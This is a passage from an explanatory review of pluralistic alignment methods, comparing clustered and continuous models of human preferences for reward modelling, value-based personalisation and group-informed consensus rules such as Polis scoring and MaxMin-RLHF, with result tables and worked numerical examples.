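Li and colleagues get around the limit by using a language model to write extra answers to each question and ranking them below all the original answers. The mixture becomes identifiable in theory if there are enough extra answers to which a group gives different scores. But nobody ranked the extra answers, so placing them last adds an assumption about people's preferences without adding evidence. The assumption is plausible but not exact. In Li and colleagues' test, separately trained models scored 81% of the extra answers below the existing ones.

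The tests used two datasets. In UltraFeedback, the groups are four criteria for judging an answer: helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following. In Persona, they are 12 simulated people who differ in age, sex and race. The next table shows how often each method put a test ranking in the right group, and how often it correctly predicted which of two answers ranked higher.

| | UltraFeedback: right group | UltraFeedback: right order | Persona: right group | Persona: right order |
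|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everybody (two methods) | – | 58.2–63.3% | – | 57.1–57.7% |
| Mixtures of Bradley-Terry models (three methods) | 26.6–27.2% | 57.7–60.6% | 18.3–19.6% | 49.6–53.2% |
| MoPLEx | 70.9% | 75.0% | 57.1% | 76.4% |

The older mixtures were barely better than guessing at finding the four criteria, and on Persona they predicted worse than a single model used for everyone, so using badly recovered clusters can be worse than using no clusters. The new method did much better, and on UltraFeedback its accuracy fell from 75.0% to 65.5% when it was limited to one model instead of four.

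Like the test on simulated firefighters, this shows that the method can recover groups, but it doesn't show that people form them. Both datasets had groups built in, and for UltraFeedback Li and colleagues kept only the questions on which the four criteria gave different rankings. On Persona, allowing more than 12 clusters brought no significant improvement, which is reassuring about the method, but the dataset had 12 simulated people.

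In a third test, on artificial data, group assignments based on pairs of items were almost random when there were three or four groups, even with 100,000 rankings. Some of this failure has a simpler cause than identifiability, which is that one choice between two items reveals little about which group made it. If three groups each judge items by their own unrelated scores, a single choice fits each wrong group half the time. Somebody who knew all three sets of scores would identify the right group from one choice only about 58% of the time.

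### Tests on real users

The most useful comparisons test models on held-out choices by real people. For *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots, and PRISM, a collection of conversations about values and controversial subjects with people from 75 countries. They kept only users with at least five comparisons, and only questions on which tastes might reasonably differ. They then dropped the pairs of answers on which five automatic judges largely agreed. The median user had 7 comparisons in Chatbot Arena and 22 in PRISM.

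The models were given a few of each user's choices and had to predict others. The test covered 89 Chatbot Arena users and 378 PRISM users who were not in the training data. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) later tested more models on the same two collections in *EpiPersona*. Each model used a language model with 3 or 8 billion parameters. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Tested by | Arena, 3 billion | Arena, 8 billion | PRISM, 3 billion | PRISM, 8 billion |
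|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAL (blends of prototypes) | Ryan and colleagues | 60.6% | 56.7% | 56.8% | 54.2% |
| VPL (continuous position) | Ryan and colleagues | 56.7% | 54.9% | 58.3% | 58.2% |
| LoRe (low-rank) | Zhang and colleagues | 53.2% | 52.5% | 53.6% | 51.7% |
| EpiPersona (discrete codes) | Zhang and colleagues | 59.6% | 57.5% | 60.2% | 58.5% |
| Bradley-Terry, unpersonalised | Zhang and colleagues | 51.9% | 54.1% | 56.6% | 57.1% |
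| Bradley-Terry, unpersonalised | Ryan and colleagues | 69.0% | 68.3% | 61.7% | 64.3% |

PAL, which blends prototypes, scored higher than VPL, a continuous model, on Chatbot Arena and lower on PRISM, with both sizes of language model. The margins of error are about 5 or 6 percentage points for Chatbot Arena and under 2 for PRISM, so the only clear difference is on PRISM with the larger model, where VPL was 4 points better. Zhang and colleagues also list results for VPL, but these match the earlier results to the last digit, so they aren't independent confirmation.

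More surprisingly, the model in the last row, which treats everybody alike, beat every personalised model in the table. It had an unfair advantage because Ryan and colleagues trained it on the full, unfiltered collections, since it needs no earlier choices from the same user. Still, the two Bradley-Terry rows differ by up to 17 points, far more than PAL and VPL differ from each other. The amount of training data and the training method seem to matter more here than whether a model places people in groups or in a continuous space. Kang likewise describes the case for personalised models as mixed, and cites a study in which unpersonalised ones often matched or beat them.

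EpiPersona falls between a cluster model and a continuous one. It turns each of a user's past choices into a list of numbers, then replaces that list with the nearest of a limited set of "codewords" used for all users. Each person is represented by a collection of codewords, so two people can share some codewords without belonging to the same group.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a version of the system that writes a description of what the user probably wants and has a language model predict the choice from it. When they left out the codewords, accuracy fell from 59.4% to 57.6% on PRISM and from 66.1% to 62.7% on Chatbot Arena. The margins of error overlap, but both drops suggest that rounding helps. A user's few choices are noisy, and rounding them to common patterns removes some of the noise along with some of the detail.

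Zhang and colleagues also compared the codewords of 45 users during training. At first the users shared almost none, but later some of them began to form clusters, and the researchers conclude that the codewords can divide users into preference clusters. The algorithm probably can divide users this way, but that is weak evidence that their preferences are actually clustered. The codewords work much like the centres in k-means, which would produce shared codes even if preferences varied smoothly across the population.

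### Weights from a questionnaire

All of these models have to infer a person's weights from a few choices. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, measure them with a questionnaire instead. They surveyed 959 Americans with a 57-item version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which gives scores for 19 values, and centred each person's scores. From these they picked 152 profiles as different from each other as possible, without sorting them into groups.

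When somebody asks for advice, a language model rates each value's relevance to the question as 0, 0.5 or 1. The system multiplies each rating by the person's score for that value and keeps the two highest products. Suppose a person scores 1.2 for security, 0.8 for achievement and −0.5 for stimulation, and asks whether to leave a safe job. If the relevance ratings are 1, 0.5 and 1, the products are 1.2, 0.4 and −0.5. The system then instructs the chatbot to favour security and achievement and to give less weight to stimulation.

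Poole and Jahanbakhsh then had another language model rate how strongly each answer expressed each relevant value, and calculated the rank correlation between these ratings and the person's own scores.

| What the chatbot received | Correlation with the person's values |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 0.13 |
| Age, gender, ethnicity and political affiliation | 0.13 |
| All 19 value scores, in words | 0.29 |
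| The selected values | 0.37 |
| The selected values, with extra training for each value | 0.52 |

Grouping people by demographics added almost nothing, while individual value scores clearly helped. This doesn't settle whether clusters or a continuum describe preferences better, because demographic groups are not value clusters. A fairer test would have compared individual scores with the average profile of each person's value cluster. The researchers also chose profiles that were as different as possible, which made any average a poor guide to an individual.

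The correlation measures only whether the answers express a person's values. Poole and Jahanbakhsh say they are not trying to predict what users would choose, and people may not want advice that repeats their own priorities. Human readers noticed a small effect from selecting values, rating the selected values 0.19 points higher than in ordinary answers on a scale from 1 to 6.

Whichever method the chatbot used, its answers also matched people who put care for others or security first better than people who put power or achievement first. The researchers suspect that the chatbot's ordinary training favours caring, cautious answers. If so, even when a continuous model represents two people's values equally precisely, the chatbot's answers can still suit one of them less well.

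### Thirty simulated robot users

The strongest result in favour of clusters comes from robotics. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) aimed to let a manufacturer offer a few ways for a robot to move, since testing a separate one for every customer would be impractical. The paper used 30 computer scripts as simulated users. Each script had its own weights for three features of a simulated robot's movement, such as stability and energy efficiency, and labelled a short stretch of movement "good" if the weighted sum was above 0.5.

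The method, PREC, first learns to summarise movements from recordings, without using anybody's opinions. It then uses a version of expectation-maximisation to group users into clusters and fit a scoring function to each. Each function also learns a little from users outside its cluster, so that the function for a cluster with few members doesn't fit their mistakes.

Kim and colleagues used 50 labels per user and compared the clusters with the scripts' true weights, averaging over four simulated robots. The best competing methods in the table, unlike PREC, had access to the three true features.

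| | 2 clusters | 3 clusters | 5 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouette, PREC | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Silhouette, best rival | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| Calinski-Harabasz, PREC | 406 | 411 | 383 |
| Calinski-Harabasz, best rival | 403 | 304 | 187 |

PREC found groups of similar users much better than its rivals when it had to make five clusters. The scores don't identify a natural number of groups, though. The silhouette is best for two clusters, and the Calinski-Harabasz index is slightly better for three. Moreover, the silhouettes for two and three clusters are hardly higher than those of people spread evenly along a line. (The comparison is rough, because three weights that add up to one vary over a triangle.)

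Kim and colleagues then trained the robots and measured how well each user's assigned robot satisfied that user's weights. On average, users did better with three or five clusters than with a separate model for each user or a version of VPL adapted to robots. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the shortage of labels. Each user gave 50 or 100, which is too few to fit a whole model or locate a person accurately in a continuous space, but a cluster can combine the labels of all its members.

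Some of the advantage came from other parts of the method. Without the pre-trained summaries and the learning across clusters, average satisfaction fell from 0.577 to 0.482 on one robot and from 0.798 to 0.786 on another. The users were simulated by scripts whose preferences were weighted sums of three features, so the test doesn't show how well clusters would work for people who judge movements in some other way.

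### Clusters can predict better without any groups

Clusters beat models with individual weights even though nothing in the scripts' scoring rule requires groups. A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose there are two populations in which each person has one weight, and the weights have a variance of 1. People are spread evenly in the first population and form two exact groups, at −1 and +1, in the second. We estimate each person's weight from their answers, with a random error whose variance is 1 if they have given few answers and 0.25 if they have given four times as many.

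We can then use the estimate as it is, or replace it with the nearest of two cluster centres. A third option is shrinkage, which pulls each estimate towards the population average, more strongly when the estimate is less certain. The table gives the average squared error of each option.

| | Even spread, few answers | Two groups, few answers | Even spread, more answers | Two groups, more answers |
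|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual estimate | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Nearest cluster centre | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Individual estimate with shrinkage | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

With few answers, shrinkage, which treats people as a continuum, has the lowest error, followed by clusters and then raw individual estimates. This order holds whether people are spread evenly or belong to two exact groups, and the errors are almost the same, so a researcher could not use these results to tell the two populations apart. With four times as many answers, clusters are the worst method for the evenly spread population and by far the best for the two groups.

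The tests on real users resemble the first two columns more than the last two, because most users had made only a few choices. The robot study had more labels per user, but also more to estimate. In either case, a better score for clusters may mean only that they handle noise better than a particular continuous model.

A few types can also reproduce a population's choices without matching real groups of people. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, look for a small set of scoring functions that splits on each pair of answers in the same proportions as people do. If 70% of people prefer one answer, functions with about 70% of the total weight should score it higher. They ignore who chose which answer, partly because they doubt that people's preferences stay the same across contexts. They accept that infinitely many mixtures of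 people could produce the same percentages, and don't try to recover the true one.

Halpern and colleagues prove that a small set of types is always enough for a good approximation. In a simplified version of their argument, k people picked at random vote on every pair of answers. If a share p of the population prefers the first answer, the average squared error of their vote is p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). With 25 people, the typical error is therefore at most 10 percentage points, and at least one set of 25 must do as well as the average set. This bound doesn't depend on the population's size or how its preferences are distributed, so 25 "types" can match the choices of four separate camps and of a smooth continuum equally well.

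## What changes when decisions are made group by group?

Dividing people into groups can change a decision even when the groups don't correspond to real kinds of people. Suppose 100 people vote on two statements about a local energy plan. Ninety accept statement S and 81 accept statement T, so S wins on a simple count. Suppose we then divide the same people into a group of 80 and a group of 20. In the larger group, 95% accept S and 80% accept T. In the smaller group, 70% accept S and 85% accept T. If we score each statement by multiplying the two groups' acceptance rates, the same votes give T a score of 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.68 and S a score of 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.665, so T wins.

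Choosing T instead of S satisfies 3 more people in the smaller group and 12 fewer in the larger one. Someone who wants to satisfy as many people as possible would therefore choose S, but wanting both groups to accept the result would be a reason to choose T.

### One consensus for everybody

It is also possible to protect minorities without forming groups. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, look for a single consensus value system that is as close as possible to everybody's own. Their method, lp-regression, minimises

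[ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ × |rᵢⱼ − cⱼ|^p ]^(1/p)

Here rᵢⱼ is person i's score for value j, cⱼ is the consensus score for that value, and wᵢ is the person's weight in the decision. The decision-maker chooses p, which must be at least 1. A higher p makes a large disagreement count more compared with several small ones.

Suppose 80 people want to give thrift a weight of 0.2 in a decision and 20 people want to give it 0.8.

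| p | Consensus weight | Average disagreement | Largest disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| ∞ | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

With p = 1, the consensus is the median, which gives the greatest total agreement, and the 20 people have no influence on it. With p = 2, it is the mean. With p = ∞, it is halfway between the two extremes. A single person who wanted 0.8 would then pull the consensus to 0.5, just as 20 people do, so this setting protects the most distant person, whether or not they belong to a sizeable minority.

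*Aggregating value systems for decision support* (Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to 795 participants in the Dutch energy consultation. With p = 1, cost-effectiveness and nature tied for first place. With p from 2 to 10, cost-effectiveness came first alone. With p = ∞, all five values tied, so the ranking can't guide a decision. Going from p = 1 to p = ∞ did give outliers some protection, cutting the largest disagreement about a value's position from three places to two while raising the average disagreement by only 8%.

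The method also combines people's views on which values are relevant to which policy options. With p = 1, the consensus was that no value was relevant to any option, because no pairing had majority support. The most popular pairing, leadership with a plan for the municipality to take charge, had 45%. With p = ∞, every pairing scored exactly 0.5. Only settings in between preserved the differences between pairings. *A General Approach for Computing a Consensus* (2024) proposes balancing several settings of p instead of choosing one.

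The weights wᵢ can matter as much as p. In a second test, Lera-Leri and colleagues combined the value systems of 34 European countries. They measured each country's preference for "religiosity" over "permissiveness" by the share of its people who call religion important. This measure is crude but illustrates the effect of the weights well. A score above 0.5 means that religiosity is preferred.

| p | Every country counts equally | Countries count by population |
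|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.504 | 0.444 |
| 2 | 0.535 | 0.495 |
| 3 | 0.548 | 0.521 |
| ∞ | 0.580 | 0.580 |

With p = 1 or p = 2, the ranking of the two values for Europe depends on whether each country or each person counts equally. With p = ∞, the weights have no effect. The result, 0.58, is halfway between Georgia's score of 0.94 and the Czech Republic's 0.22, so the other 32 countries' scores could be anywhere between those two without changing it.

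### Several agreements instead of one

A consensus halfway between two camps may represent nobody. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets people settle on several agreements instead of one. Each person starts with their own weights for the values, ratings of how well each option serves each value, and limits on how far they are willing to change those weights and ratings.

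The procedure links two people if their differences are within both their limits. Each person then moves a little towards the people they are linked to, while a pull towards their original position holds them back. After every round, the procedure breaks links between people now too far apart and adds links between those now close enough. In the end, everybody who is connected, directly or through others, shares one agreement, so the whole population reaches a single agreement only if the final network connects everybody.

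People resist change more on values they care about. If two friends rate a private car 3 and 1 for safety on a scale from 1 to 7, and give safety weights of 0.6 and 0.4, their agreed rating is about 2.4 rather than the plain average of 2, because the friend who cares more about safety has more influence on the rating.

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues tried the method on 876 participants in the Dutch consultation. They set the same limits on how far each participant would move, based on how far apart pairs of participants were, rather than asking the participants themselves.

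| Limit on differences | Number of groups |
|---|---|
| First quartile of the distances between pairs | 45 |
| Median | 8 |
| Third quartile | 3 |
| Maximum | 1 |

The number of groups therefore depends on the limits the researchers chose and is not evidence of how many kinds of participant there were. The tightest limits produced one large group and many tiny ones, often of one person. The researchers preferred the eight groups, which fitted people almost as well as the 45 and were easier to interpret.

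The eight agreements led to very different policies. Making the municipality a major energy supplier came first in one group and last in another. Across the whole consultation, it had received the fewest points, averaging fewer than 5 out of 100. The groups that ranked it first may be small, or a ranking calculated from people's values may not match what they would choose.

The procedure also doesn't strictly enforce people's limits, because it compares their current positions with each other, not with where they started. In a long chain of people who each differ slightly from the next, such as a population spread evenly along a line, the people at the two ends could drift into an agreement that neither would have accepted at the start.

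Separate agreements work best when each group can follow its own. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that a municipality could adopt different policies in different areas, if members of a group tend to live near each other. But if the municipality needs one policy for everybody, it has to combine the agreements and decide how much each group counts. Lera-Leri and colleagues propose a similar two-step method for future work, which would find a consensus within each community and then one across communities. In the thrift example, the two communities would settle on 0.2 and 0.8. Weighting the communities equally gives 0.5, while weighting them by size gives 0.32. Equal weighting gives each of the 20 people in the smaller community four times the influence of each of the 80 in the larger one.

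### Serving the worst-off cluster

Chatbot developers face the same problem when users disagree about what makes a good answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they use people's choices between pairs of answers to train a reward model that scores answers. They then train the chatbot to give answers that score highly.

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when groups with different preferences share one reward model. The model learns the average of the groups' choice probabilities, weighted by group size. Suppose 80% of people choose the longer of two answers 70% of the time, and the other 20% choose it only 10% of the time. The model learns a probability of 58%, so the chatbot will favour long answers, which the smaller group dislikes.

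Chakraborty and colleagues prove that the error in a group's reward model is at least

ε × (1 − group's share of the population) / 4D

where ε measures how distinct the group's preferences are and D limits the size of the numbers that describe an answer. For equally distinct groups, this minimum is four times as large for a group with 20% of the population as for one with 80%. They also trained a language model on preferences about film reviews. A majority wanted positive reviews and didn't care about length, while a minority wanted concise reviews and didn't care about tone. The model wrote positive reviews but ignored the wish for concise ones.

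To avoid this, MaxMin-RLHF uses expectation-maximisation to sort people into clusters and fits a separate reward model to each. It then trains a single chatbot to maximise

the minimum, over all clusters, of (the cluster's average reward − β × the chatbot's drift from its original behaviour)

The number β controls how far training may change the chatbot. Because only the minimum counts, improving answers for a cluster that is already doing better brings no gain. The objective also ignores cluster size, so a cluster with 2% of users can determine the result. *MPO* (2025) adds that training can be unstable and that fitting several reward models takes a lot of computation.

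The objective also requires comparing rewards between clusters, which people's choices alone don't allow. Adding 5 to every score in one cluster's reward model wouldn't change the model's predictions, which depend only on the differences between scores, but that cluster might no longer have the lowest average reward. Somebody has to decide what counts as equally good treatment for two clusters before an algorithm can find the worst-off one.

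### Group-informed consensus on Polis

Polis is an online platform for public consultations. Participants write short statements and vote on each other's, and the platform clusters people who vote alike. To calculate a statement's "group-informed consensus" score, Polis essentially multiplies together the share of people in each group who accept it, as in the opening example. A statement therefore needs support in every group to score well.

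*Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes how vTaiwan, a public consultation project in Taiwan, uses the Polis platform before holding in-person meetings. In a consultation on regulating AI, Polis identified five opinion groups.

The score can change a lot when the groups change, even if every vote stays the same. The next table shows this for the 100 voters from earlier. In the third row, the group of 80 is split into two halves with identical acceptance rates. In the last row, one person who accepts T but not S moves from the smaller group to the larger one. The last two columns give the lowest acceptance rate among the groups, which is the worst-off rule applied to votes.

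| Sizes of the groups | S, product | T, product | S, lowest rate | T, lowest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.900 | 0.810 | 90% | 81% |
| 80 and 20 | 0.665 | 0.680 | 70% | 80% |
| 40, 40 and 20 | 0.632 | 0.544 | 70% | 80% |
| 81 and 19 | 0.691 | 0.676 | 74% | 80% |

T wins under the product rule only when the groups have 80 and 20 people. Splitting the large group makes S win, because that group's opinion then counts twice. Moving one person between groups also makes S win. The worst-off rule favours T in all three divisions, so it is steadier here, but it would be less steady if a split produced a small group with unusual votes.

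### For and against deciding by group

The main argument for using groups is that a minority may otherwise lose every time. If the same 20 people are outvoted on each question, a simple count never gives them what they want, however strongly they feel. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues similarly warn that a single value system can misrepresent a diverse society. A high average can hide this problem. Their own measure of representativeness can hide it too, because it averages over people and so gives a small group little weight.

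The argument for giving a minority extra weight assumes that the same people are in the minority from one question to the next. If different people lose each time, the losses even out and there is less reason for the extra weight. Polis forms new groups in each consultation from the votes on that subject, so a group in one consultation may have no counterpart in the next.

Critics can object that the group boundaries are too unstable to base important decisions on. Polis uses k-means clustering and chooses the number of groups by silhouette score, so it will show at least two groups even if opinions vary smoothly. *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026) examines how the developer, the convener and the participants shaped 119 Polis conversations. The developer chooses the algorithm, the convener chooses the opening statements, and the participants add their own statements, so all three can affect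 the groups.

Small groups make the problem worse. In the vTaiwan consultation, 104 people voted online. Five groups would average about 21 members, so one person's vote would change a group's acceptance rate by about five percentage points. In our example, if one member of the group of 20 switched from accepting T to rejecting it, S would win by 0.665 to 0.640.

The organisers could reasonably respond by checking the result under several groupings. They could resample the voters, vary the number of groups, and recommend only statements that score well nearly every time. This would show whether the decision depends on where the group boundaries fall. T would fail this test under the product rule.

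Another objection is that groups misdescribe their members. Fourteen of the 20 people in the smaller group accept S, so a rule that rejects S on the group's behalf goes against most of its members' votes. The rule also doesn't protect the four people in the larger group who reject S, because their group mostly accepts it. Counting people partly in each group, according to their probability of belonging to it, would make the boundary between groups less sharp but wouldn't remove this problem. The decentralised method lets people stay out of an agreement they dislike, but if many do, there are too many agreements to be useful.

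*Probably Approximately Consensus* (2026) places opinions on a line instead of dividing people into groups. It treats each participant as approving an interval of that line and looks for the interval with the most approval. It also accounts for how much an issue matters to the debate, since people may all approve of something only because they take it for granted. This method suits opinions that vary continuously better than clustering does. But if it counts everyone's approval equally, 80 people will again outweigh 20.

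The extra weight for small groups also makes the score easier to manipulate. In the division into 80 and 20, one more vote for T raises its score by 0.04 if it comes from the smaller group and by 0.011 if from the larger. If a few organised voters formed their own cluster and all rejected a statement, a plain product would give it a score of zero, even if everyone else accepted it. *Quantifying and Mitigating Consensus Disparity in Social and Information Networks* (2025) finds a related weakness in models of how opinions spread through networks, where the consensus can depend heavily on whether one particular group takes part, even when opinions differ little.

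One way to limit this is to raise each group's acceptance rate to the power of its share of the population before multiplying. A tiny cluster then has much less effect unless it rejects a statement unanimously, and splitting a group into identical halves changes nothing. But S now wins by 0.89 to 0.81, because the smaller group has lost its extra weight. That extra weight protects minorities but also lets small clusters distort the result, so the organisers have to decide which groups deserve it.
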